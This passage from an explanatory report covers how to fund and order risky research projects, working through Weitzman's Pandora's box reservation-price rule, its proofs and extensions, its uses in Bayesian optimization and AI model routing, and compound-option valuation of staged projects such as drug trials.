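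The episode exposes a weakness in how they applied the rule. The answer depended on the future price of oil, a market uncertainty that building more coal plants could not reduce. Their model treats the 1990 price as known, so it can be used to decide whether to start at a given forecast, but not whether to wait and see if the forecast holds.

Waiting would have been cheap by the model's figures. At 5 percent interest, delaying the whole program for a year costs at most about 5 percent of its value, which is $2.5 million if the program is worth $50 million and $100 million if it is worth $2 billion. A government that had waited from mid-1980 to early 1983 would have seen oil prices start to fall before it paid for any plants. The Corporation waited by accident, and Landsberg and his colleague Michael Coda thought this "may have been fortunate". They wrote in 1983 that if it had moved quickly,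 the government might have had to choose between paying off its guarantees and adding subsidies to get the plants finished.

Supporters would answer that this arithmetic leaves out the program's main purpose. Congress wanted protection against another interruption of foreign oil, and a country can't build that protection after the interruption has begun. The model could account for security by lowering the cost per barrel, and a large enough reduction would have justified an early start. Weitzman and colleagues made no such adjustment because they found most of the other arguments for subsidizing the fuel questionable.

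Congress used its freedom to stop, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the plants' results. Oil was cheap, the budget deficit was large, and Congress was impatient after four years with little to show. Weitzman and colleagues had advised shelving an unpromising program "at least until conditions appear more favorable." Landsberg feared that the government would instead give up on the technology, which he expected to become competitive as oil ran down. By then, one of the Corporation's projects had begun to produce the kind of information he wanted. Cool Water, a California plant that made gas from coal and burned it to generate electricity, started up in 1984 with a $120 million price guarantee and seemed to be working well.

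## Which of several rival projects should be tried first?

The funding rule applies to one project at a time. A funder who builds coal-fuel plants one after another, each using a rival process, must also decide which to build first. Weitzman had already solved a version of this problem, which he called "Pandora's problem", in 1979.

A searcher faces several closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. For each box, she knows the chance of every possible reward, the cost of opening it and how long she must wait to learn what is inside. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and can stop whenever she likes. She then keeps only the best reward she has found, or a fallback she had from the start. She can't take a reward from a box she hasn't opened, and she learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one.

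In research, each box is a different technology that could meet the same need. Opening a box means developing that technology, and the reward is what it would save. Weitzman pointed out that the model also describes a job seeker who can apply to several firms and a shopper looking for the lowest price.

The searcher could in principle compare every possible plan, but with 20 boxes, more than a million combinations of boxes might still be closed. Weitzman proved that the searcher needs only one number for each box.

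### The reservation price

Suppose the searcher has one closed box and the offer of a sure reward z. If she opens the box, she pays c now, waits for the result x, and then takes the better of x and z. The *reservation price* of the box is the value of z that makes her indifferent between opening it and taking z immediately:

z = −c + β·E[max(x, z)].

Here β is the discount factor, which is today's value of a dollar that arrives when the result does. At 10 percent interest a period, it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, for a wait of one period and 1/1.21, or about 0.83, for two. (In a footnote, Weitzman notes that 1 − β can also stand for the chance that an investigation causes an accident that ends the search.) Rearranging the equation gives

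**c = β·E[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − β)z.**

The first term on the right is the average amount by which the box's reward exceeds the sure reward, in today's money. The second is what the searcher loses by waiting for the sure reward. If there is no delay, β is 1, and z is the level at which the expected gain over z equals the cost of opening the box.

The best plan then follows two rules:

- If the searcher opens a box, it should be the closed box with the highest reservation price.
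- She should stop when the best reward in hand exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

Each box's reservation price is calculated without considering the other boxes, and as if the searcher will stop after opening that box. Surprisingly, these rules still give the best order for a searcher who can continue.

### Alpha and omega

Weitzman's example is a company that wants a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use only one. The interest rate is 10 percent per period.

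| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 15 | 20 |
| Time to develop | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Savings | 100 or 55, with equal chance | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing |
| Average savings | 77.5 | 48 |
| Value if it is the only project | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |

The company should start with omega because it has the higher reservation price, even though alpha is cheaper, faster and less risky, and saves more on average.

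If the company starts with alpha and saves 100, it should stop, because 100 exceeds omega's reservation price of 58.0. If alpha saves only 55, trying omega is just worthwhile, because with 55 to fall back on, omega is worth −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 55)/1.21 = 56.0. The whole plan is therefore worth −15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 56.0)/1.1 = 55.9.

If the company starts with omega, it stops after a success and develops alpha after a failure. Alpha alone is worth 55.45, so this plan is worth −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 55.45)/1.21 = 56.3.

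The advantage of trying omega first is less than 1 percent, and it depends on the interest rate. At an interest rate of 11 percent, the reservation prices are 54.8 for alpha and 54.1 for omega, so alpha should go first. A higher rate lowers omega's reservation price more because its savings take twice as long to arrive.

The difference is larger without delay or interest. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, a survey by Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), reworks the example this way and finds reservation prices of 70 for alpha and 140 for omega. Starting with omega is then worth 78, compared with 75 for starting with alpha. A company that starts with alpha will go on to omega whatever it finds, because even alpha's best result, 100, is below 140. A company that starts with omega avoids paying 15 for alpha one time in five, which saves 3 on average.

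The best order in which to try projects differs from the order of their value. Under the best plan, the company tries omega first but ends up using alpha four times out of five. Losing omega would reduce the value of the best plan from 56.3 to 55.5, whereas losing alpha would reduce it to 19.7.

### Why risky projects go first

Only rewards above a box's reservation price, z, affect that price. If alpha's worse outcome were zero instead of 55, its value as the only project available would fall from 55.5 to 30.5, but its reservation price would still be 55.8. The searcher can always open a box later, so the only reason to open it now is the chance of a result good enough to make other boxes unnecessary. A modest result may be a useful fallback, but it would be just as useful if found later.

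Spreading out the possible rewards without changing their average either raises the reservation price or leaves it unchanged. The table shows three boxes that each cost 10 to open, with no delay and an average reward of 100.

| Possible rewards (equal chance) | Reservation price |
|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 90 |
| 140 or 60 | 120 |
| 200 or 0 | 180 |

Weitzman concluded that projects with a low probability of success and a high payoff should be among the first a searcher investigates, even though she may be less likely to end up using them. He considered this one of his paper's main results.

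The formula is especially simple for a project that either succeeds and pays R, with probability p, or fails and pays nothing. Without delay, the condition is c = p(R − z), so

**z = R − c/p.**

A project that costs c and pays R with probability p has a reservation price of R − c/p, where c/p is the average spending per success for someone who keeps trying projects of this kind. Consider two projects that each cost 20, one with a 50 percent chance of paying 100 and the other with a 10 percent chance of paying 500. Each has an expected profit of 30, but their reservation prices are 60 and 300, so the searcher should try the second project first. If all the projects would pay the same R, the searcher should start with the one with the highest probability of success per dollar. People who search for lost objects already used this rule.

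Under this formula, a sponsor could also move a project up the order by exaggerating its best-case payoff. Claiming that the long shot would pay 550 instead of 500 raises its expected profit by only 5 but its reservation price by 50. The reservation price rises by the full amount of the exaggeration, however unlikely the best case is. A funder who uses the rule should therefore check claims about the best outcome most carefully, although they are often the hardest to check.

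### Two ways to prove it

Weitzman's proof compares plans that open two boxes in a different order. For example, suppose projects A and B cost c_A and c_B, succeed with probabilities p_A and p_B, would pay the same reward, and are both worth trying. The chance that at least one succeeds is the same in either order, so only the average cost matters. Starting with A costs c_A + (1 − p_A)c_B on average, because the searcher pays for B only if A fails, and starting with B costs c_B + (1 − p_B)c_A. Starting with A is cheaper if c_A/p_A is less than c_B/p_B, which is also when A has the higher reservation price.

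The full proof is by induction on the number of closed boxes. With one closed box, the rules follow from the definition of z. Weitzman then assumes that they are right for any m closed boxes and proves them for m + 1.

Suppose a searcher starts with box k, although box j has a higher reservation price. Once she has opened k, only m boxes remain closed, so she should follow the rules from then on. Weitzman compares this plan with another that opens j first and stops if the result is at least as high as the next-highest reservation price. If it isn't, she opens k and then follows the rules. He shows that the second plan is worth more by writing the difference in value as a sum of terms, none negative and one always positive. So starting with k can't be best, and the rules hold for m + 1 boxes too.

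This proof shows that the rules work but gives little sense of why. Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016), in *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, gave a shorter proof for the case without delay. Suppose an investor offers to pay the cost of opening a box in return for any part of the reward above z. By the definition of z, the average excess over z equals the cost, so the investor breaks even on average. The searcher pays nothing, and the box is worth the smaller of x and z to her.

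In the version of the example without delay, alpha is then worth 70 or 55 to her, and omega 140 or nothing. Because looking is free, she can open both boxes and take the better one, which is worth 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78 on average. This equals the value of the best plan when she pays the costs herself.

No plan can have an average payoff above the average of the highest capped reward. The investor breaks even only if the searcher always takes a reward that exceeds its cap. If she opens a box, finds a reward above its cap z and then takes a different one, the investor has paid for the excess but doesn't receive it. A searcher without an investor bears this loss herself.

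Weitzman's rules avoid the loss. The searcher always opens the closed box with the highest reservation price, so if she finds a reward above that price, it also exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed, and she stops and takes it. The rules also leave her with the highest capped reward. Any box she leaves closed has a reservation price no higher than either the reward she takes or the reservation price of the box it came from, so its capped reward can't be higher. A similar argument applies to the boxes she opened and passed over.

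The plan that starts with alpha breaks this condition when alpha yields 100 and omega yields 240, which happens one time in ten. The company then takes omega and forgoes the 30 by which alpha exceeded its cap of 70. The average loss is 3, which is the whole difference between 78 and 75.

The argument requires that the decision to open a box doesn't depend on what is inside it, which is true when the boxes reveal nothing about one another. Beyhaghi and Cai note that related ideas appear in earlier work and that other economists found the same argument independently.

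Kleinberg and colleagues developed the proof to study auctions in which bidders must pay to find out what an item is worth to them, as when technology companies investigate a start-up before buying it. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until someone buys. Each bidder waits to investigate until the price has dropped to her reservation price, because she then knows she can buy at that price or less. In simulations based on start-up takeovers and US timber sales, other common auction formats typically lost a few percent of the possible gains because bidders' investigations were badly coordinated.

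### Choosing costly experiments

Most recent uses of the rule are in machine learning. An engineer who trains a model must choose settings such as how quickly it learns, and testing each combination of settings means paying to train the model. *Bayesian optimization* uses the results so far to predict how well each untested combination would do, with a margin of error, and then chooses the next test. According to *The Gittins Index* (2025), most major technology companies use this method in production. If each test has a cost and the engineer decides when to stop, the task is Pandora's problem, except that the boxes are related, so a good result for one combination suggests that similar ones will do well too.

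Weitzman's proof doesn't cover boxes whose contents are related. Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, use his selection rule as an approximation. After each test, they update the predictions, recalculate the reservation price of every untested combination of settings and test the one with the highest. They expect this to work best when there are many settings to tune, because most combinations are then so different that testing one does little to improve predictions about the others.

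The usual method selects the test with the highest expected improvement per dollar. If all tests cost the same, it makes the same choices whatever that cost is, whereas reservation prices favor riskier tests when testing is cheap. In experiments with fixed budgets, the reservation-price method matched or beat its rivals on two practical problems, controlling pests and landing a simulated spacecraft. It did poorly on a third, in which a robot pushes objects, and methods based on expected improvement did best. The researchers suspect this was because their predictions allowed for more separate peaks in performance than the problem had.

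Those experiments tested only the selection rule, but Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the stopping rule in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*. The engineer must first put accuracy and computing time on the same scale, for example by deciding that an extra percentage point of accuracy is worth 1,000 seconds. The researchers proved that a search using both of Weitzman's rules does at least as well, on average, as one that stops after its first test. This guarantee is weak, but they found that many other combinations of selection and stopping rules fell short of it in practice.

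They also compared seven stopping rules on 35 tuning tasks, using reservation prices to choose the tests. Weitzman's rule ranked in the top three on 21 to 26 of the tasks, depending on the price of computing time, compared with the 15 expected if the rules were ranked at random. When the task was to choose the size of a neural network, a simple rule that stops after five tests without improvement did better than Weitzman's rule on two of three image datasets.

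### Choosing among answers and models

The boxes can also be a language model's answers to one question. Developers often generate a fixed number of answers, score them with an automated scoring model and keep the best. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply the stopping rule instead. All the boxes are alike, so the order doesn't matter, but the distribution of scores is unknown in advance, so their method estimates it from the answers generated so far. Because only high scores affect z, the method fits a curve only to the scores above the median. It calculates a deliberately high estimate of z and stops when the best answer's score exceeds it.

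The method was tested on 200 prompts with four small language models and two scoring models. It matched the quality of generating a fixed number of answers while generating 15 to 35 percent fewer, and the reduction was larger when the quality target was stricter. Quality was measured by an automated score, so the tests don't show whether people would find the answers equally good.

*Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses reservation prices to decide which of several AI models should answer a question. The system always has an initial prediction of how well each model will do, which takes little compute. It can use more compute to get a better prediction, for example by reading the first few words of a model's reasoning. A model is worth checking if its reservation price, calculated from the initial prediction and that prediction's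 margin of error, is high enough.

The table shows the average loss from choosing a model other than the best one, plus the cost of checking. Each number is an average over a range of checking costs, and lower is better.

| Method | Mathematics (2 models) | Factual questions (3 models) | General questions (over 100 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.393 |
| Check every model | 0.128 | 0.141 | 2.356 |
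| Check models with close predictions | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.389 |
| Use reservation prices | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.386 |

Reservation prices did at least as well as every alternative. Their advantage over the simpler method of checking close calls was clear only for factual questions, where a check meant searching a collection of documents. Fisch and colleagues also helped the simpler method by giving it the same number of checks that the reservation-price method had chosen to make. Their system is also an approximation, because it goes beyond Weitzman's rules: it can choose a model without checking it, and it adjusts for similarities between models.

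### Boxes that open in stages

Weitzman's searcher must pay the full cost of opening a box before learning anything about what is inside. He thought that research a funder can abandon midway would be very hard to model well. Beyhaghi and Cai explain that Kleinberg and colleagues later found a version of his rule that covers such research. In this version, a box has a reservation price at every stage, and the searcher always pays for the next stage of the box whose current reservation price is highest.

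In the two-stage project from the start of this report, stage 1 costs 10 and reveals whether the payoff is 160 or 40, and stage 2 costs 100. If stage 1 reveals a payoff of 160, the reservation price is then 160 − 100 = 60. If it reveals a payoff of 40, the reservation price is 40 − 100 = −60. Before stage 1, the reservation price is the z that solves 10 = ½(60 − z), which is 40.

Suppose the funder also has a rival project with a reservation price of 30. It should pay for stage 1 of the two-stage project first, because that project's reservation price is 40. Good news from stage 1 raises the price to 60, and the funder should finish the project. Bad news lowers it to −60, and the funder should switch to the rival. If the rival's reservation price were 50, the funder should start with the rival and turn to the two-stage project only if the rival's reward was below 40.

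*The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to projects in which some early stages produce something usable. A partly trained model, for instance, may already be usable. If stage 1 in the example also produced a prototype worth 50, whatever the news, the project's reservation price would rise from 40 to 45. The searcher can also pause one project, work on another and come back.

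Vu and colleagues proved that advancing the project with the highest price is still the best plan if work on one project gives no information about the others. When it does, they showed, no rule that considers each project separately is always best. They checked the first result on small problems that a computer can solve exactly, not on real training runs.

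## When does the simple rule for ordering projects fail?

Weitzman warned that his rule depends on the model's assumptions more than readers might suppose. He listed nine features of real research that he had left out, but he still felt that something like the rule would be part of any best plan. Economists and computer scientists have since dropped the assumptions one at a time, and the rule remains optimal in some of these cases but not others.

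### Adopting a project untested

Weitzman's searcher can't use a box she hasn't opened. This assumption fits a technology that doesn't exist until someone develops it, but not an optional test such as a pilot plant, because a company can skip the pilot and build the full-size plant. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2018) lets the searcher take a box unopened.

In Doval's example, a student can visit universities before choosing one. The table changes this to a choice between two manufacturing processes and multiplies her numbers by 20.

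| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a pilot test | 5 | 5 |
| Savings | 100 (25%), 40 (50%) or 20 (25%) | 60 or 0, with equal chance |
| Average savings | 50 | 30 |
| Reservation price | 80 | 50 |

Under Weitzman's rule, the company should test A first, which is worth 51.25, but testing B first is worth more. If B would save 60, the company should test A as well, in case A saves 100. If B would save nothing, the company should adopt A without a test, because even A's worst result is better than nothing, so a test couldn't change the choice. This plan is worth −5 + ½(65) + ½(50) = 52.5. If each test cost 10 instead of 5, the company should adopt A immediately, which is worth 50, compared with 45 for testing B first.

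Doval gives each box a second number, the *backup value* b, which solves c = E[max(b − x, 0)]. A searcher whose fallback is worth b is indifferent between testing the box and taking it untested. Unlike the reservation price, which depends only on a project's good results, the backup value depends only on its bad ones. Process A has a backup value of 40. If A were the only process available, the company should adopt it untested when its fallback is worth less than 40, test it when the fallback is worth between 40 and 80, and ignore it when the fallback is worth more than 80.

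With several projects, these two numbers aren't enough to determine the order, which can depend on the first test's result. Suppose the company first tests a third process that has a small chance of saving a great deal. If that process is worthless, the company should test B next, as before. If it would save 40, the company should test A next, because testing A is worth 53.75 and testing B is worth 52.5. Once the company can save 40 with the third process, it no longer gains anything by adopting A untested, so the advantage of starting with B disappears.

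Fu, Li and Liu (2022) proved in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* that finding the best plan is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. One of these is deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. They showed how to turn any such list into a set of boxes whose best order reveals the answer. Their boxes have only three possible rewards, so the problem is hard even when the rewards are simple.

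The best plan still has a simple form. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2022) proves that the searcher needs only two fixed orders and switches between them at most once. She starts with the first order and reserves one box, A in the example, to take untested. If she finds a good enough reward, she switches to Weitzman's rule. Otherwise, she takes the reserved box. Choosing the first order is the hard part, since 20 boxes can be arranged in more than two quintillion ways.

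Both teams also found methods that get as close to the best plan as the user likes, in a time that grows as a power of the number of boxes. In Beyhaghi and Cai's method, that power rises as the permitted error shrinks, so the result matters more in theory than in practice. A simpler approach is to choose one box that the searcher may take only without opening it, require her to open any other box before taking it, and apply Weitzman's rule. Repeating this for each box, and once with no box chosen, gives n + 1 plans for n boxes. The best of them is always worth at least 80 percent as much as the best possible plan. In the example, it is worth 51.25, about 98 percent of the best possible plan's value.

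Doval proved that Weitzman's order remains best when all tests cost the same and the projects have the same average reward, with each one a more or less spread-out version of the others.

### Projects that teach about one another

Weitzman assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. But drilling a well reveals something about nearby sites, and a failed drug casts doubt on similar drugs. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things equal, a searcher should favor a box whose reward is closely related to the rewards in other boxes, because she also learns about them by opening it. He saw no simple way to turn this into a rule.

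*Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that the rule can still work when boxes come in types and opening one teaches the searcher only about others of the same type. Suppose an oil company can drill many sites in two regions. Each well costs 10, and a successful one is worth 100. The company initially puts the chance of success at 50 percent in region 1 and 30 percent in region 2. After r failures in a region, it divides its original estimate by r + 1. If every well fails, the reservation prices change as follows.

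| Failures so far (region 1, region 2) | Price, region 1 | Price, region 2 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 80 | 67 | Drill region 1 |
| 1, 0 | 60 | 67 | Drill region 2 |
| 1, 1 | 60 | 33 | Drill region 1 |
| 2, 1 | 40 | 33 | Drill region 1 |
| 3, 1 | 20 | 33 | Drill region 2 |
| 3, 2 | 20 | 0 | Drill region 1 |
| 4, 2 | 0 | 0 | Stop |

A company that was certain of the 50 and 30 percent figures would instead keep drilling in region 1 until it ran out of sites.

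Adam proved that recalculating the prices in this way is best if no result is too encouraging. After each result, the price of that type must either not rise or be no higher than the reward just found. This condition fails when a poor reward is very good news about the next box, as with a successful pilot plant. Suppose a pilot costs 10 and earns nothing, but shows whether a full-size plant, costing 60, would pay 100 or nothing, with equal chance. Treated as two boxes, the pilot and the plant each have a reservation price of −10, so a searcher following the rule would open neither. Yet building the pilot, and then the plant only after good news, is worth −10 + ½(100 − 60) = 10.

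The rule can also fail when the results of one type of project give information about another. In an example based on Adam's, a company has a fallback worth 50 and two projects that cost 10 each to investigate. Project 1 yields 0, 50 or 100, and project 2 yields 0, 60 or 95, with equal chances. Their reservation prices are 70 and 65. Suppose project 2 yields 95 exactly when project 1 yields 100. Whichever project the company investigates first, the other is then not worth investigating. Starting with project 1 is worth 56.7 on average and starting with project 2 is worth 58.3, so the company should start with project 2, despite its lower reservation price. A long shot normally goes first because the searcher can turn to other projects if it fails. Here a failure makes the other project unattractive too, so the company should start with the project that is worth more on its own.

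A general solution is unlikely when rewards are related. According to the survey by Beyhaghi and Cai, Chawla and colleagues (2020) studied a searcher who knows how the rewards are related only from past examples. Even to come near the best plan, she would need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of boxes. If she wants to minimize the price she pays plus her search costs, an efficient method can at least find a fixed order whose total cost is within a constant factor of the best fixed order's. If she wants to maximize her reward minus search costs, they showed that no efficient method can guarantee even that. Both goals lead to the same best plan, but the second is harder to approximate because the reward and the search costs can both be large while the difference between them is close to zero.

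### Projects investigated in stages

The pilot plant causes no trouble if the company treats it as the first stage of the full-size plant and not as a separate box. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' rule for boxes that open in stages, the project then has a reservation price of 20 before the pilot, so the company should build the pilot. (The regrouping doesn't work if the same pilot informs several rival plants.)

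By letting the searcher abandon a project midway, this version of the rule connects Weitzman's search model with his funding model. Take the two-stage project from the beginning of this report, with mean payoff R, stage costs K₁ and K₂, and news that moves the expected payoff up or down by σ₁. If the searcher would stop after bad news, the reservation price before stage 1 solves K₁ = ½(R + σ₁ − K₂ − z), so

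**z = R + σ₁ − (2K₁ + K₂).**

The project was worth starting if R + σ₁ exceeded 2K₁ + K₂, or equivalently, if its reservation price z was above zero. For a funder with a rival reward in hand, z would have to exceed that reward instead.

The same reasoning applies to the Roberts–Weitzman rule for projects with many small stages. A sure reward of y reduces the funder's gain from the project by y, so the funder should continue only if the expected benefit minus y is above the cutoff. The reservation price is therefore the expected benefit minus the cutoff.

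| (Cost to completion 100 for both) | Project P | Project Q |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 100 | 60 |
| Uncertainty, σ | 50 | 100 |
| Cutoff | 79 | 30 |
| Reservation price | 21 | 30 |
| Value if it is the only project | 7 | 4 |

A funder choosing between these independent projects should start with Q, although P is worth more on its own. If Q's estimate is still 60 after half the money is spent, its cutoff will have fallen to 15 and its price will have risen to 45. Because less spending remains, a funder who has made progress on a project has a reason to continue it that doesn't depend on sunk costs.

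The result requires the searcher to complete the stages in order and to finish them before using the project. The survey by Beyhaghi and Cai covers two cases where these conditions don't hold. If the searcher can skip a partial inspection and go straight to the full one, no simple rule is known to be best, though a plan that decides in advance how to inspect each project can achieve at least 63 percent of the best value. If she can take a project at any point while information arrives gradually, the best plan can be complicated even with two projects.

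Pavan and Fershtman (2020), in *Sequential Learning with Endogenous Consideration Sets*, give a condition under which a reservation-price rule still works when the searcher can commit to a project before learning everything about it. Once she can commit, further investigation must either raise the value of committing or lower it below her fallback. Letting her adopt a project without testing it violates this condition, because a test can show that a project that looked good on average is mediocre but still better than nothing.

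Their model also lets the searcher look for new projects, which Weitzman's does not. Looking has its own reservation price, and she does it when that price is the highest. If the prospects of finding something good don't worsen over time, then once she starts looking, she never returns to the projects she already knew about, because looking stays more attractive than they are. If the prospects do worsen, she may return to them later.

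### When more than the best result counts

In Weitzman's model, the searcher benefits only from the reward she keeps. He noted that a cheap, low-risk project might be worth doing first if it supplied modest benefits while the search continued. A student choosing a main subject also benefits from every course she takes along the way. Olszewski and Weber (2015) used this example in *A more general Pandora's rule?* to ask how far the rule extends.

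A searcher can recalculate the reservation prices after each result, using whatever total payoff they care about. There is a proof that this rule is best for all costs and all possible rewards only if the best result counts for one amount and every other result counts for a smaller amount that depends on that result alone. Suppose a company can license any technology it develops but doesn't use, for a tenth of its savings. Every technology then earns at least a tenth of its savings, and the best one also earns the other nine-tenths. In Weitzman's example without delay, the license income lowers alpha's average cost from 15 to 7.25, and its additional reward for being best is 90 or 49.5. Its reservation price rises from 70 to 75.5, while omega's stays at 140.

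In the published version of *A More General Pandora Rule?*, Olszewski and Weber conclude that any such problem is Weitzman's problem with adjusted costs and rewards. Their result rules out only one natural way of extending the reservation price, and a simple rule still works in some special cases. If all successes are identical and each additional one is worth less, the company should try projects in order of cost per success, c/p, starting with the lowest, and stop when the next project's cost per success reaches the value of one more success. Suppose three projects cost 10 each and succeed with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5, so their costs per success are 20, 30 and 50. A first success is worth 100 and a second adds 40. If the first two projects produce one success, the company should skip the third. If both fail, it should try the third.

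### Limits on time and money

A funder may be able to afford only some of the investigations. If the company in Weitzman's example can try only one project, it should choose alpha, although it should start with omega when it can try both. Weitzman noted that his rule gives the best order for opening a given list of boxes, but that choosing the list takes a laborious comparison.

Fixing the list in advance can be a mistake. Suppose three projects cost 1 each and the company can investigate two. X yields 0, 60 or 200, with equal chance. Y yields 50 for certain. Z yields 100 with a 30 percent chance and otherwise nothing. The best fixed pair, X and Y, is worth 102. The company can raise this to about 106 by investigating X first, then choosing the safe Y if X yields 0 and the risky Z if X yields 60. A tight deadline has a similar effect to a limit on the number of investigations, and Weitzman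 expected it to favor less risky projects.

His rule also covers only one investigation at a time. If the company in his example develops alpha and omega together, it pays 35 immediately and expects 110 two periods later, for a net present value of 55.9. Trying omega first is worth 56.3, so developing both together costs the company only 0.4 here, even though it often pays for a technology it won't use.

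## How is a project of several stages valued as an option?

A *call option* is the right to buy an asset on a set date at a price fixed in advance, the strike price. The holder buys if the asset is then worth more than the strike price, and otherwise loses only what the option cost.

A company that pays for stage 1 of a project gets the right to pay for stage 2, and it will use that right only if the project then looks worth the money. If there is also a stage 3, paying for stage 2 buys another option, so paying for stage 1 buys an option on an option, called a *compound option*. Option formulas come from financial markets, where prices move whether or not anyone acts, so they suit market uncertainty, which the funding rule leaves out.

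### A two-step tree

Suppose a finished project would be worth 100 today, and this value rises or falls by 50% each year. A company can pay 20 for stage 2 after one year and 105 for stage 3 after two years, and it gets the project only if it pays for every stage. The interest rate is zero. What is the most it should pay for stage 1 now?

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
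| Value of the finished project | 100 | 150 or 50 | 225, 75 or 25 |
| Value of the company's option, after paying for any stage then due | 20 | 40 or 0 | 120, 0 or 0 |

The calculation works backward from the last stage. After two years, the company pays for stage 3 only if the project is worth 225, for a gain of 225 − 105 = 120. After one good year, the right to pay for stage 3 is worth ½ × 120 = 60, so the company pays 20 for stage 2 to get that right, a net gain of 40. After one bad year, the right is worthless and the company stops. Today, the right to continue to stage 2 is worth ½ × 40 = 20, so stage 1 is worth buying at any price below 20. Committing to stages 2 and 3 now would be worth 100 − 20 − 105 = −25.

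The ½ gives the option's correct value because it is the weight at which the project's value neither rises nor falls on average. It is not an estimate of the chance of a good year. After one good year, an investor could buy four-fifths of the finished project for 120, using 60 of her own money and a loan of 60. A year later, her share would be worth 180 or 60, leaving her with 120 or nothing after repaying the loan. The option pays the same amounts, so it must also be worth 60, whatever the chance of a good year.

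### Geske's formula

If the tree has many small steps instead of two large ones, its value approaches a formula that Geske (1979), in *The valuation of compound options*, derived for the stock market. Shares in a company with debt are themselves options, because the shareholders can pay off the debt and keep the company or walk away. An option to buy those shares is therefore an option on an option. Kwok, in *Compound options*, gives the formula in a form that, for an asset that pays no income in the meantime, reduces to

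**C = S·N₂(a₁, b₁; ρ) − X₂e^(−rT₂)·N₂(a₂, b₂; ρ) − X₁e^(−rT₁)·N(a₂).**

| Symbol | Meaning for a staged project |
|---|---|
| C | The most the company should pay for stage 1 |
| S | Today's value of the finished project |
| X₁, T₁ | Cost of stage 2 and the time until it is due |
| X₂, T₂ | Cost of stage 3 and the time until it is due |
| r | Risk-free interest rate |
| σ | Volatility, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the project's value |
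| S* | Project value at T₁ at which the right to pay for stage 3 is worth exactly X₁ |
| N(a) | Chance that a standard normal variable is below a |
| N₂(a, b; ρ) | Chance that two such variables with correlation ρ are below a and b |

The remaining terms are

- a₁ = [ln(S/S*) + (r + σ²/2)T₁] / (σ√T₁), and a₂ = a₁ − σ√T₁
- b₁ = [ln(S/X₂) + (r + σ²/2)T₂] / (σ√T₂), and b₂ = b₁ − σ√T₂
- ρ = √(T₁/T₂).

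The formula adds up the same three amounts as the tree. The company receives the project only if it pays for both later stages, an outcome with a weight of ¼ in the tree and N₂(a₂, b₂; ρ) in the formula. It pays for stage 2 more often, with a weight of ½ in the tree and N(a₂) in the formula. The table compares the tree and the formula at a volatility of 50 percent.

| | Tree | Formula |
|---|---|---|
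| Average value received | 56.3 | 46.8 |
| Average payment for stage 3 | 26.3 | 24.9 |
| Average payment for stage 2 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Value of the compound option | 20.0 | 14.4 |

The answers differ because a two-step tree only roughly approximates continuous change. In the formula, S* is about 104, so the company should pay for stage 2 only if the finished project would by then be worth at least that much.

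Each additional stage adds a condition to the joint probability. *The generalized sequential compound options pricing and sensitivity analysis* (Lee, Yeh and Chen, 2007) gives a valuation for any number of stages, with interest rates and volatility that can change over time.

### A drug, from the last phase back to the first

After laboratory and animal tests, a new drug goes through three phases of trials. Phase I checks safety in a few volunteers, Phase II looks for a benefit in patients, and Phase III tests the drug on many more patients. The company then files for approval. In *Valuation of a Biotechnology Firm*, Kellogg, Charnes and Demirer used estimates of costs and success rates from the 1990s. These figures are too old to show what a drug costs today, but they show how the method works.

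An approved drug is worth $113.7 million on average. All amounts below are in 1994 dollars, discounted to the start of the project. The value of each stage is its chance of success times the value of the next stage, minus its own cost.

| Stage | Cost ($ million) | Chance of success | Value just before paying ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing for approval | 1.6 | 75% | 83.7 |
| Phase III | 10.4 | 85% | 60.8 |
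| Phase II | 4.2 | 50% | 26.2 |
| Phase I | 2.0 | 75% | 17.6 |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 11.2 | 90% | 4.6 |
| Discovery | 2.0 | 60% | 0.8 |

The project is worth about $0.8 million at the start. A calculation that assumes the company will pay for every phase instead gives an average loss of $16.7 million. The drug has a 12.9 percent chance of approval, so its average payoff is $14.7 million, against a total cost of $31.4 million.

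A drug that fails Phase I does not go on to Phase III, so the company never pays for the later trial. Drug companies commonly account for this with *risk-adjusted net present value*, which weights each cost by the chance of having to pay it, as the table does. Option methods can also include the freedom to stop developing a drug that works but won't sell.

In these data, one approved drug in five falls into the two poorest sales categories and is worth less than $5 million. If the company learned this just before Phase III, it would stop and save the $11.9 million still to be spent on trials and filing. Knowing the category at that point would raise the project's value at the start from about $0.78 million to $1.15 million. The gain is proportionally large, but small beside the $17.5 million that comes from stopping after failed trials.

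### What applications have found

Kellogg and colleagues valued Agouron, a company developing the HIV drug Viracept, by adding up the values of its projects. They used both a decision tree like the one above and an option tree that included the chance to develop a second drug later.

| Date | Decision tree ($ per share) | Option tree | Actual share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1994 | 4.31 | 4.51 | 5.63 |
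| October 1994 | 5.70 | 5.87 | 5.63 |
| June 1995 | 7.17 | 8.51 | 11.81 |
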